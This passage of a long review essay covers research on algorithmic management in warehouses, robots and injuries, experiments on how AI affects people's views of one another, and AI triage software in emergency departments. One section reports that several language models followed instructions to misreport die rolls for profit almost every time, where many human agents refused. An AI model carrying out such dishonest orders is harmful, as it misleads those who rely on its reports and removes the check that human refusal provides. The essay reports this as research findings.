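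Yet many also said they felt freer than in earlier jobs. A picker liked that everything depended on her own performance, so she didn't have to "lick the boss's boots". A stower remembered a manager elsewhere who wrote everyone's ranking on a board and went through it in front of the team. A gay picker, who had been "a bit of a sensation" at his last workplace, was happy to disappear in the crowd.

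Some of what Amazon's warehouse workers in Poland praised had little to do with software. Amazon paid them on time, counted their overtime correctly and followed the contract, which several of their previous bosses hadn't done. A small firm with paper timesheets could do the same, but in 2020 Polish labour inspectors found breaches of the law at 68% of the employers they checked, so an employer that met its obligations stood out. Amazon also had rules on respectful behaviour, and managers enforced them. The software more plausibly explains the anonymity and the sense that a worker's numbers matter more than her boss's opinion of her.

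Miszczyński and Zanoni interpret this using Karl Marx's ideas. They argue that workers consent to the work because, although it estranges them from what they do and from one another, it also frees them from older kinds of dependence. A simpler reading is that the job was hard but better than their last one. It is hard to tell from the interviews which reading is right, because workers would complain about the job and stay in either case.

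Polish workers at Amazon felt free of the boss's favour, while British and American workers there felt they needed it, probably because the two groups were comparing Amazon with different employers. A manager who can waive a warning is a smaller threat than an owner who can withhold wages, but the warning matters more to someone who has always been paid on time.

### The same work, from a person or a machine

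An experiment at a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba comes closer to testing whether workers think software is fairer than a human boss. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) randomly divided pickers into two groups for 15 days. One group scanned a barcode to get each list of items to fetch, and the other received each list from a person. An algorithm had actually drawn up all the lists by the same rule, and the work was identical.

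Pickers who got their lists from an algorithm rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average rating and one in the top sixth. They also picked 16 to 18% more efficiently. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the experiment covered 50 workers, a number the researchers call small, and nearly 4,500 lists. A second field experiment with different workers gave similar results, and Americans who imagined being pickers in an online experiment also thought the algorithm was fairer.

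So workers can feel more fairly treated when their treatment hasn't changed. Bai attributes the effect to belief in a fair procedure, and Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* points out that it doesn't depend on whether the algorithm is actually fairer. If a belief about the source of a list can make work feel fair, it can also make work feel unfair, which is a reason to be cautious about the complaints in the interviews too.

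The comparison is also limited because neither group kept the old practice of taking a printed list from a pile on a table. The gap could therefore mean that the machine pleased pickers, or that they were annoyed by a human distributor, whom they could suspect of giving friends the short lists. Dong and colleagues might have found no such difference in their online experiment because the human judge was a researcher who had never met the workers and had no friends among them to favour.

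The Alibaba experiment also tested only how pickers got their tasks. The pickers earned an hourly wage, and neither group faced a new target or penalty. The experiment is good evidence that people may welcome an impersonal way of sharing out work, but it didn't test what they would think of a program that logged their toilet trips.

### What the robots changed

At older sites, pickers walk to the goods. Jane, a composite character that Ustek Spilda and colleagues based on several British workers' accounts, could easily walk 15 or 16 km a day. At newer sites, low robots slide under the shelves and carry them to a worker standing at a fixed station. Some workers who had moved from a manual site to a robotic one agreed with Amazon that the robots had made parts of the job easier.

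They also said that the pace had gone up. One put the expected rate at about 70 items an hour at the manual site and at least 180 at the robotic one. The news organisation Reveal had found a similar jump in the United States, from about 100 items an hour to as many as 400 (Carrier Management, 2020). Work at the stations is also lonely. One British worker called picking "a kind of cage" because you spend ten hours with nobody on either side of you.

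(The British evidence comes from interviews with 22 workers and visits to two sites between late 2022 and April 2024. The researchers also spoke to strikers on picket lines and got background from the GMB trade union, so their sources may lean towards the discontented. Amazon read the report before publication and commented on it.)

These accounts can't separate the effects of the robots from those of other differences between two Amazon sites. Kowalski (2025) tried to do so in *Unfulfilled* by surveying 1,506 hourly workers about their jobs at 16 warehouses of another company, an American retailer he calls Sigma. In five warehouses people pulled carts by hand, in six the goods travelled on conveyor belts, and in five people worked with robots. The table shows the workers' answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

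| | Carts | Robots | Conveyors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who answered | 309 | 624 | 573 |
| Job satisfaction, raw average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 65.5 |
| Job satisfaction, adjusted gap from carts | – | −6.2 | −6.4 |
| Say over one's own work, adjusted gap | – | −6.6 | −6.8 |
| Variety and learning, adjusted gap | – | −5.9 | −6.4 |
| Job security, adjusted gap | – | −6.9 | −6.7 |
| Alienation, adjusted gap | – | +6.0 | +4.1 |

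The gaps are small. Satisfaction is slightly higher at the robotic sites until Kowalski adjusts for factors such as the survey date, a separate trial at some of the sites, and workers' pay and age. The adjustments are reasonable, but with five robotic sites, the results depend heavily on them. Kowalski acknowledges that the survey can't show that the robots caused the differences.

On these measures, warehouses with robots hardly differ from those with conveyor belts, which suggests that software able to sense and respond to workers has not brought in a new way of treating them. Kowalski concludes that the robots are one more means of managerial control, like the older machines.

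At the sites with robots, workers whose robots moved around the building with them reported better jobs than workers whose robots brought shelves to a fixed station. Those at fixed stations felt less supported and less secure, and found the work physically harder. Delfanti had described this trade-off at Amazon, where workers walked less but stood confined and isolated, and got sore from repeating the same few movements.

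Robots didn't raise the pace of work at Sigma. Neither the productivity standards nor workers' output differed significantly among the three kinds of warehouse. A robot that can deliver a shelf every few seconds makes a higher rate possible, but a company can apparently install one without raising the rate.

### Injuries

Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran analysed injury records from more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States between 2016 and 2020. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries but a sharp rise in minor ones, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Severe injuries include broken bones and traumatic falls, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025). Many of the minor injuries come from repeated movements. Both results make sense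 for a worker who no longer hauls a loaded cart around the building and instead reaches into a shelf every 20 seconds.

Company records obtained by Reveal seem to contradict this. They showed that serious injuries were more common at Amazon's robotic sites between 2016 and 2019, according to *Amazon's 'Safe' New Robot Won't Fix Its Worker Injury Problem* by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American labour unions. Different definitions of a serious injury probably explain much of the conflict. Reveal counted an injury as serious if it led to time off or restricted duties, which a bad wrist can do without any broken bones. Amazon says its own data for 2022 show lower injury rates at robotic sites than at the others.

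Comparisons between Amazon and other companies raise the same difficulty. The Strategic Organizing Center's *'Get back to work'* reports that in 2024 Amazon employed 39% of American warehouse workers and had 56% of the industry's serious injuries. Amazon's serious injury rate was therefore about twice that of all other warehouses combined. The center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) also puts the rate at nearly twice that of Amazon's peers. Amazon objects that its competitors report their injuries under different industry codes. It claims that its injury rate in Britain is less than half the average for transport and warehousing.

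Amazon reported in its review of 2025 that its rate of injuries needing more than first aid had fallen by 43% in six years, and its rate of injuries requiring time off work by 70%. The larger fall could mean that the worst accidents have declined most, or that more injured people stay at work on lighter tasks. The Nation (2024) cites an analysis by the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, in which 5.1 of every 100 Amazon workers were moved to other duties because of an injury, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the industry.

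A US Senate investigation led by Bernie Sanders accused Amazon of manipulating its worker injury data. Amazon replied that Sanders's staff had relied on a debunked analysis (Axios, *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges*, 2024).

Robots seem to have prevented some of the worst injuries at Amazon, but fast, repetitive work at fixed stations seems to have caused many smaller ones. Robots also raise output, so a company might buy them even if it cared nothing for its workers' safety. The fall in broken bones is therefore weak evidence of how much Amazon values its workers.

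### Easier to teach, easier to replace

An employee who wrote Sigma's training materials told Kowalski that a picker could work with the robots after an hour of instruction. Learning the older methods took several weeks, partly because people had to learn where everything was. Sigma's average wage is about $22 an hour, so three weeks of training would cost about $2,600 in pay, although trainees do pick some items during that time. The company therefore loses much less when an experienced picker leaves a robotic site.

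This treats workers as interchangeable, which Nussbaum calls fungibility, but some workers benefit from it. The Polish warehouse hired almost anyone, and a stower with no qualifications said she had been able to "climb high" there because nobody asked about qualifications. An employer has more reason to be choosy when a job takes weeks to learn.

Workers can become easier to replace without losing their jobs. According to its personnel records, Sigma laid nobody off after it brought in robots. Even so, workers at its robotic sites felt less secure in their jobs than those who pulled carts, perhaps because they had noticed how quickly a newcomer could learn their work.

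Amazon workers in Britain said that more than three spells of sickness in six months led to disciplinary action, which blocked promotion for half a year. "It's like you can't be sick," one of them said. But Amazon had also kept on a number of long-serving staff who could no longer lift heavy things, and had given them lighter tasks. A colleague feared that automated picking was now taking those tasks away. If he was right, it remains to be seen whether Amazon will still find a place for these workers when it has no light work to give them.

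### How the company views its workers

If an institution's view of people is what it records and ranks them by, much of Amazon's view of a picker is scans per hour and the gaps between scans. This view is narrow even by the company's own standards, because it leaves out work the company wants done. A worker who taught new staff had to enter a special code by hand so that the system would not count the time as "doing nothing."

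Two of the workers Cheon interviewed, who had helped supervise others, thought the numbers had also changed how they saw people. One spent so long with records of who had moved what that he stopped caring who the person was. The other, who assigned pickers to tasks, said that on busy days she would send someone picking for ten hours and "forget to even say hi to them". She disliked this and tried to resist it, but she also blamed the volume of orders. A foreman working on paper might well have forgotten too when a shipment was late, and two people's memories aren't enough to separate the effect of the software from that of the workload.

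Amazon regularly asks its American staff, when they log in, whether their manager treats them more like a number than a person. Cheon and Erickson take the question as a sign that nearly everybody feels that way, but a company might ask it just to find the few managers who behave badly. Amazon does record something about how its workers feel, whatever it then does with the answers.

Workers' standing, meaning their claim to a hearing and to reasons, is weak but not absent. A picker can usually explain a gap to a manager, and British workers could appeal against negative marks, though success depended on the discretion of managers and personnel staff. Reasons were harder to get than a hearing, and none of the British workers had received a clear explanation of how Amazon calculated the target. Several US states have since addressed this complaint with laws on warehouse quotas. Amazon provides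 boards where staff can post questions, but some said that critical posts disappeared or got a standard reply.

These studies compare manual warehouses with robotic ones, or jobs at Amazon with workers' previous jobs. They can show that work under this system is often exhausting and that some people still prefer it to working for a bad boss. But none of them followed a warehouse before and after its managers adopted such software, so they can't show that the software made the company value its workers less than it would have if managers had timed them with stopwatches.

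It is also uncertain how well Amazon represents other employers. Cheon and Erickson expect its methods to spread because competitors take pride in copying them. But the Joint Research Centre's survey showed that software sets the pace for few workers in the EU, and Sigma installed robots without raising its standards. In 2019, pickers at an Alibaba warehouse still took their lists from a pile on a table.

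## Whether contact with AI changes how people see one another

Psychologists can randomly assign some people to work under a machine, or show them one, give others something slightly different, and then measure how both groups judge or treat other people. This is a little like rerunning a shift at Amazon without the software to find out whether it made supervisors care less about their teams, which nobody can do.

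### Less help for colleagues

In *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*, Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues (2023) tested whether people under an algorithmic manager become less willing to help others. They ran five studies with 3,153 people and preregistered the hypotheses and methods of each, which makes it harder to search for a favorable result later.

The researchers first surveyed workers in transport, distribution and logistics. Those managed by algorithms were less inclined to help their colleagues, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as firm size, job satisfaction and income. But firms that were already unfriendly may be more likely to use algorithms, so the team also ran a field experiment with a German van-rental company. About 1,000 gig workers wrote slogans for the company's social media, some guided and evaluated by an algorithm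 and the others by a person. Afterwards, the researchers asked them all for advice to pass on to other slogan writers.

TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024) reports that workers managed by an algorithm offered roughly 20% less advice than the other group, and that their advice was worse. The quality of the two groups' slogans did not differ significantly.

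Granulo and colleagues attribute the effect to objectification. They argue that people under an algorithmic manager come to see others more as things, and so feel less inclined to help them. The slogan experiment may also have a simpler explanation. People who have written for a human judge can guess what the judge liked and pass it on, but it is harder to guess how an algorithm evaluates slogans. Advice from people judged by an algorithm could therefore be shorter and worse even if they saw their colleagues no differently.

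In another of the studies, participants read about a workplace where a manager either evaluated performance or planned schedules, alone or with an algorithm. Willingness to help fell only when the algorithm was involved in evaluation. This fits the result from the Alibaba warehouse, where pickers felt more fairly treated when an algorithm assigned picking lists without evaluating anyone. Every version of the workplace in this study had a human manager, so companies may not avoid the problem by keeping a human in charge.

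In the logistics survey, regular contact between workers seemed to protect against the effect. If that is right, the worst arrangement would be for software to evaluate people who work alone, much as it does at Amazon's fixed picking stations.

The experiment with 504 Mechanical Turk workers seems to contradict all this, because it hardly mattered whether an algorithm or a researcher judged them. Dong and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no difference" and "some difference". For the share of workers who took the test seriously (63.9% under the algorithm, 64.3% under the researcher), the data fit "no difference" about 26 times better. For how fairly careful workers felt treated after losing the bonus, they fit it 16 to 18 times better. This is evidence that there was no difference, which is stronger than failing to find one. The result also differs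 from what people expect. In the same team's UK survey, people who thought an AI manager would disrespect them were much less willing to accept one.

But Dong and colleagues didn't ask workers how they felt about one another, so the two results are compatible. People may work just as well under an algorithm and feel no worse treated while becoming less generous to their colleagues, which an employer who measured only output wouldn't notice.

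### Less respect for people under software

Other people may also think less of a worker who reports to a machine. Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, asked 229 full-time employees in the United States how much status their job gave them, and then how much it would give them if an AI-based algorithm replaced their boss. The average rating fell from 5.14 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale. Status here means respect and admiration from others, unlike standing, which doesn't depend on anyone's admiration.

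The researchers attribute this to people assuming that an algorithm can manage only simple work. In their third study, 203 people imagined having a job rating social media posts and getting a new boss. Those whose new boss was an algorithm expected others to see the job as less complex (3.84 against 4.37). They also expected less status (3.92 against 4.21), though that difference could be due to chance. In two later studies, people made the same inference about other workers, and the inference persisted when GPT-3, an early language model, actually gave participants instructions, feedback and pay incentives.

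It is less clear how much people mind being managed by an algorithm. When participants could choose which real remote-work vacancies to see, 51% chose the ones with an algorithmic manager, though this was during the pandemic and some may just have been curious. The assumption that algorithm-managed work is simple may also be fading, since language models can now direct complex tasks.

If managers share the assumption, it could affect how a company treats people. A researcher who has studied how people judge the creativity of AI-managed teams told VKTR that managers might invest less in the people on those teams. Someone could then miss out on training or promotion because an AI had supervised them. This is still a prediction, since the experiments measured only beliefs.

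### When a machine seems to have feelings

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, studied people who only saw or read about a machine. They argue that the more a machine seems to understand and express emotion, the less human actual people seem. All five of their main studies were preregistered and recruited participants online.

| Participants | Machine with more apparent emotion | Comparison | Result (more emotion against comparison) |
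|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | Video of a humanoid robot dancing | Same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh working conditions, from 1 to 7: 3.04 against 2.64 |
| 451 | Same dancing video | Same parkour video | Dehumanization of people in general, from 1 to 7: 3.32 against 2.99 for an ordinary robot, 2.83 against 3.16 for one with superhuman vision |
| 651 | Therapy program that responds to emotions | Program that summarises questionnaires | Dehumanization: 3.12 against 2.86 |
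| 280 | Article on AI's great emotional skill | Article on AI's emotional limits | Chose an Amazon gift card after reading about its warehouses: 65% against 52% |
| 331 | Customer-service assistant that adapts to the caller's mood | Assistant that summarises the caller's details | Gave a $0.25 bonus to a mental-health fund for service staff: 37% against 50% |

The harsh conditions in the first study were meal-replacement shakes instead of meals for factory workers, tiny capsule rooms as a dormitory, and wristbands to track warehouse workers' every movement.

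Kim and McGill explain the results by *assimilation*, in which an example shifts people's judgement of a whole category towards itself. In earlier research, people who had just thought about a politician involved in a scandal trusted politicians in general less. A machine with apparent feelings could similarly lead people to see human beings as less human, because they rate it as human enough to be a relevant example, unlike other machines, but still far less human than a person.

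Suppose someone rates people at 88 out of 100 for humanness and an emotionally skilled assistant at 39. If the assistant counts as one of ten examples when she thinks about what people are like, her average falls to (9 × 88 + 39) / 10, or about 83. The one-in-ten weight is invented, but the drop is close to the one in the customer-service study, where participants who had read about the mood-sensitive assistant rated a human operator at 83.7, compared with 88.3 among the others.

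An example can also be too unusual to count as part of the category. People then compare the category with it, and their judgement of the category moves away from the example, which psychologists call a *contrast* effect. People who compare themselves with Michael Jordan, for instance, think they are less athletic. In the second study, Kim and McGill told some participants that the robot could also see in infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray. For these participants, the dancing robot made people seem *more* human than the parkour robot did. This counts against the idea that people look down on humans because machines outperform them, since the superior robot should then have lowered their view of humans the most.

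Intelligence alone did not have this effect. The third study included a medical program that made sophisticated diagnoses but showed no sign of feeling. Participants who read about it dehumanized people no more than those who read about the questionnaire program. The therapy program, by contrast, raised ratings of what Haslam calls mechanistic dehumanization, in which people seem cold and machine-like, from 2.77 to 3.13.

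If Kim and McGill are right, the danger would come from chatbots and assistants that sound warm, especially where customers move from one to a human employee. Much of the software in this debate, such as Amazon's tracker or a hospital's program for predicting missed appointments, doesn't seem to have feelings, so it shouldn't have this effect.

These effects are also small. The gap in support for the harsh working conditions is 0.38 of a standard deviation. In a random pair with one participant from each group, the one who had watched the dancing would be more supportive about 61 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. The difference for the tracking wristband, the condition most like real warehouse software, could be due to chance (2.97 against 2.58). Several of the other results only just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance.

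A more serious limitation is that every group in the five main studies saw or read about some machine. The studies compare kinds of AI, so they can't show whether people think less of each other in a world with AI than in one without. In the gift-card study, the comparison article stated that machines lack "intrinsic human empathy", which may have reminded its readers of what is special about people. The gap could then have arisen because these readers thought better of humans, rather than because the other group thought worse of them.

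### Robots as outsiders

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin summarise four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists. Some participants read about advances in AI, while others read about something else, such as trees, or read nothing. All then rated how essential various traits are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that machines seemed unable to have, such as humour, personality and beliefs. They rated logic, memory and language, which AI seemed to share, no lower than the others did.

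This result is more encouraging than Kim and McGill's, but it concerns which traits people consider essential to being human, not how much they see those traits in others. A manager could decide that humour is essential and still see little of it in their staff. The experiments also took place in the months before ChatGPT appeared. Language models have since begun to joke and show personality, so people may now consider different traits essential.

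Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, suggest that robots can make people from different groups seem more alike. Christians and Muslims may seem very different from each other, but when a robot is present, it is obvious that both are made of flesh and blood. The paper reports six studies with 3,312 participants in total.

In the most concrete of these studies, 729 people played the treasurer of an imaginary future community. They had $3,000 in bonuses to divide among 30 workers, an average of $100 each, and saw each worker's photograph and job title. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less than White workers on average. When the community also included robots, the gap was $1.29. The gap between White and Asian workers also shrank, from $2.58 to $1.18, but that change could be due to chance.

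The other studies are less persuasive. In one, with 323 people, those who read that robots were taking human jobs reported slightly less anxiety about immigrants and people of other races, religions and sexual orientations than those who read that robots were a fad. In another, 599 people rated members of such groups as possible doctors, politicians or spouses for their children. Their ratings were nearly 8 points higher on a 100-point scale if they knew they would also be rating a humanoid robot. Perhaps they felt closer to other humans, or perhaps the people they rated just seemed more acceptable when compared with a robot. In the fifth study, with 583 people, writing about robot workers led participants to identify with more human groups, but their overall prejudice didn't change.

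Outside the laboratory, the pattern can reverse. IFOW's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?*, a summary of the research, notes that countries with the fastest automation have high levels of prejudice towards outsiders. Jackson and colleagues suggest this is because people who experience automation as a slow loss of jobs, with no obvious cause, compete with one another for the jobs that remain. People are more likely to feel solidarity if they can see a robot taking somebody's place.

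Even if robots do reduce prejudice, this wouldn't refute Kim and McGill, because people can come to see all humans as more alike and also as slightly less human. For example, a manager who sees all staff as interchangeable may still treat ethnic groups fairly.

### Lower pay without complaint

Workers' reactions matter to employers too. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, set up a small factory inside Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and turn them into tools. They hired 382 regular players, who had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager graded the worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned a bonus of nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents.

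Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI manager graded workers on how fast they progressed towards the pickaxe, using rules people had written. It paid 18 cents, about 40% less. Its workers still rated their treatment as just as fair, and their motivation did not clearly drop.

No worker saw their own pay fall by 40%, because each had the same kind of manager throughout and didn't know what other managers paid. The AI also saved money mostly by grading less generously. Human managers gave the top grade 46% of the time, though only 31% of workers had described themselves as advanced. The AI gave it 1% of the time and graded nearly everyone as intermediate, the level most workers had given themselves. It was less likely than the human managers to grade people above their own estimate, but not clearly more likely to grade them below it, so many of its workers had little reason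 to be angry.

Workers' sense of fairness depended heavily on whether the grade was above or below their own estimate when a human manager gave it, but much less when the AI did. Dong and colleagues think people take a machine's verdict less personally because they don't suspect it of disrespect. When a human manager gave the grade after seeing the AI's recommendation, workers reacted much as they did to any other human manager.

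Workers' anger restrains employers. A foreman who gives half his crew low grades has to face them afterward. Some will argue, others will slow down, and the best may leave, so he probably marks down fewer people than he would like to. If a program gives the same low grades and the crew accepts them, the company saves the money and gets no warning that anything is wrong. Dong and colleagues call this "silent exploitation".

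A second AI, trained on the judgements of online workers who had watched videos of the game, paid only 11 cents a round. Its workers felt less fairly treated and lost motivation. The experiment lasted about 40 minutes, and workers couldn't talk to their manager or to one another, so they couldn't find out that others earned more. Amazon's warehouse workers can talk to one another for years, and many are angry about targets that software calculates. People seem least likely to complain when they work alone, for short periods, and don't know what others earn, as on many online platforms.

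An employer may also be able to soften complaints by giving an algorithmic manager human-like traits. *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* (Fousiani, Cremer and colleagues, 2026) found that people reacted less negatively to broken commitments when the algorithmic manager had such traits. This fits poorly with Dong and colleagues' explanation that a machine escapes blame because it is impersonal. Fousiani and colleagues also warn that human-like traits could undermine accountability, since employees might hold the software responsible.

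### Leaving the wrongdoing to a machine

Software can also make it easier to give an order that one wouldn't give to a person face to face. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this, most of them using a die-rolling game. Participants roll a die ten times in private and report each number, which nobody can check. They earn one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six.

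When people reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

- Some had to state what the machine should report for each possible roll. About 75% were honest.
- Some chose a set of examples for the machine to learn from, and could pick honest or dishonest ones. About 50% chose the honest set.
- Some only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 15% set it to full accuracy.

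These figures come from a study of 597 people. A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced very similar figures.

Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that most people don't like to think of themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" knows they have ordered a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit has asked only for a good result and can leave the method to the machine. Delegation creates moral distance between the person who wants the result and the act that produces it. Similarly, an executive who would never tell a supervisor to punish people for being ill might be comfortable telling a program to reduce the cost of absence.

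The distance comes more from the vagueness of the order than from the machine. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for both a human agent and a machine. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating. There was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as the human agents and paid them to follow instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, many refused and reported honestly, whereas three language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) complied 98% of the time and a fourth, Llama 3.3, complied 79% of the time. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of each instruction. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current ones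 would behave.

The human refusals are relevant to institutions regardless of what the newest models do. An agency that wants to turn away people with valid claims has traditionally needed clerks to do it, and some clerks will object, delay or talk to a journalist. Software without a specific safeguard may carry out the order. But misreporting a die roll is far less serious than denying someone a benefit, and a person who cheats for a few cents might hesitate if a family stood to lose its income.

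### From individuals to institutions

Most of these experiments exposed people to a machine for minutes and measured the effect immediately afterwards. Kim and McGill write only that brief exposure changed attitudes "at least transiently". To explain how a hospital or an insurer behaves, the effect would have to last through months of daily contact. It might grow with repetition or fade as people got used to the machine.

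The shift in attitude would also have to occur in people with the power to act on it. Online participants who warm slightly to meal-replacement shakes don't decide what employees are fed. A personnel director might, but would also have to consider a budget, employment law and perhaps a trade union. Even after watching the dancing robot, participants on average still disapproved of the shakes, so a board made up of them would probably have rejected the idea. Small shifts in attitude matter more where opinion is evenly divided, or where many people make small decisions separately. If thousands of customers each become a little ruder to call-centre staff, the staff will notice, even though the company's own view of them hasn't changed.

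Finally, the attitude would have to affect what the institution records or does. For example, managers who thought less of staff managed by software would have to give them less training or reject more of their appeals. An institution's rules can prevent this. If every worker has a right to a hearing, a manager has to hold one even for a worker they have a low opinion of.

Applying the experiments on pay and cheating to institutions takes fewer of these assumptions, because nobody has to see other people as less human. Managers who think well of their staff could still set a cost target and never look at how the software meets it. Workers who would have argued with a foreman could accept a low grade from a program. This would make an institution harsher only if workers couldn't compare their treatment and nobody between managers and workers had the authority to refuse the target.

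Those conditions vary between workplaces, and researchers could check them. At a company that introduced automated evaluation branch by branch, they could compare branches by how often workers appealed, how often the appeals succeeded, and how much time experienced staff spent helping newcomers.

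## Patients ranked by software: triage and coverage decisions

Surgeons and nurses ranked patients long before hospitals had computers. In the Napoleonic Wars, the French army surgeon Dominique Jean Larrey treated the wounded in order of how badly they were hurt, regardless of military rank. Doctors now call this triage, from the French word for sorting. In most American emergency departments, a nurse assigns each arriving patient a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 on the Emergency Severity Index.

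Ranking people requires a decision about what should put someone ahead. Suppose three patients are waiting for one free bed. A man with chest pain may die within the hour, so he comes first if the hospital goes by urgency. A woman worn down by years of kidney disease may have the greatest need, although waiting another hour would make little difference to her. A teenager with an infection would recover completely after a day of antibiotics, so she comes first if the hospital goes by expected benefit, and probably also if it goes by cost.

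People still decide which patients get priority when software ranks them, and whoever chooses the outcome a model predicts has already made much of that decision. Ranking patients by their predicted need for intensive care puts the most urgent cases first. A prediction of how many days of care a patient will use is most useful to someone who pays for that care by the day.

It also matters what the institution does with the prediction. Some software *orders* care, by influencing who is first in the queue, and some *limits* it, by influencing when care or payment for it stops. A patient whom a nurse ranks too low still sits in the waiting room, where someone may notice that he is getting worse. If an insurer stops paying too early, the patient goes home or pays the bill, and the insurer may never hear what happened next. In a queue, one patient's longer wait is usually another's shorter one,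 whereas the money from a shortened stay goes first to the insurer. (The two can overlap, since some people give up on a long queue and leave.)

### Sorting the emergency queue

The largest test of triage software in ordinary use covered 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States. R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues published it in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025.

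*AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, describes software that uses what a nurse records when a patient arrives: age, sex, how the patient got there, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems. From these it estimates the probability that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, the probability that they will need emergency surgery, and the probability that they will be admitted. If either of the first two passes a set threshold, the software recommends triage level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission guides the choice between levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommended level within seconds, with reasons in plain language, and can choose a different level.

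The researchers compared the 180 days before each department adopted the software with the 180 days after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Critically ill patients identified at triage | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Visits at levels 1–2 (most urgent) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Visits at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Visits at levels 4–5 (least urgent) | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time from arrival to a care area | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |
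| Median total stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses identified about four more of every hundred critically ill patients while assigning fewer people overall to the urgent levels, so they weren't just being more cautious. The middle group shrank most, which helps patients because that group usually waits longest. People at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast track that doesn't require a bed.

However, the study had no comparison hospitals. The departments adopted the software between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was changing who came to hospital, and seasons could also have affected the results. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers attribute about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the software. They didn't follow patients beyond the emergency department, as Jikguard points out in *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), so it isn't known whether better sorting saved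 lives. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same departments, lists Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, the business behind the software, as an employer of some of the researchers.

The rest of the literature is weaker. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026), a review published in October, pooled four studies of adults in emergency departments. The models would assign a higher risk to a patient who became critically ill than to one who didn't about 87 times in 100. The review concludes that this doesn't establish better outcomes for patients. A model can rank people well and still do harm if a hospital sets the threshold for "urgent" in the wrong place. Using assumed thresholds, the reviewers project that AI-assisted triage might miss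 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms.

### Race, and what the hospital gained

Ordinary triage also treats patients unequally. In *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) studied 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments. Black and Hispanic patients tended to get less urgent triage levels than White patients. Yet when patients had the same main symptom, doctors later examined the Black and Hispanic patients more intensively, which suggests that nurses had ranked some of them too low. A team at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system, found that Black patients had 20% greater odds of receiving the wrong level, according to AHRQ's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*. The team plans to introduce its own triage software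 at 21 sites, partly to reduce this gap.

The software in Taylor's study seems to have narrowed the racial gap in triage. *Racial Disparity Report spotlights AI triage inequities*, a blog post by AI CERTs, which sells training courses, gives figures from the companion paper. The share of severely ill patients whom nurses identified rose by 7.7 percentage points among Black patients and 2.4 points among White patients. If those second-hand figures are right, the group that human triage had served worst gained the most. The software didn't take race as an input, but that alone wouldn't guarantee this result, because vital signs and medical histories can differ by race for reasons that include earlier neglect.

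The same may not be true of other tools. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of software for general practice, found only four studies from real clinics, all on tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees. None of the studies compared accuracy between social groups, although the researchers had the data to do so.

The departments also used the time they saved to see more people. Visits rose by 9.6% (7,795 over 180 days), or about 14 more a day in each department. Levin and colleagues report that the hospitals did this without adding staff or space, and that revenue rose by $15.4 million. They estimate that $12.6 million of this was extra operating margin if most of a department's costs are fixed, but only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same to provide.

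A hospital that cared only about revenue would therefore have wanted this software too, so its adoption isn't evidence of concern for patients. It isn't evidence of indifference either, because the hospital still ranked people on the same levels, 1 to 5, and seriously ill patients got attention sooner. Nurses and doctors may see the 14 extra patients a day differently, but the figures for waiting times and revenue don't include their views.

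### What nurses do with a score

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that is easy to miss in its first hours. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, a program called Sepsis Watch estimates which emergency patients are likely to develop it. A specialist nurse watches the scores on a tablet and phones the doctor in charge about anyone at high risk.

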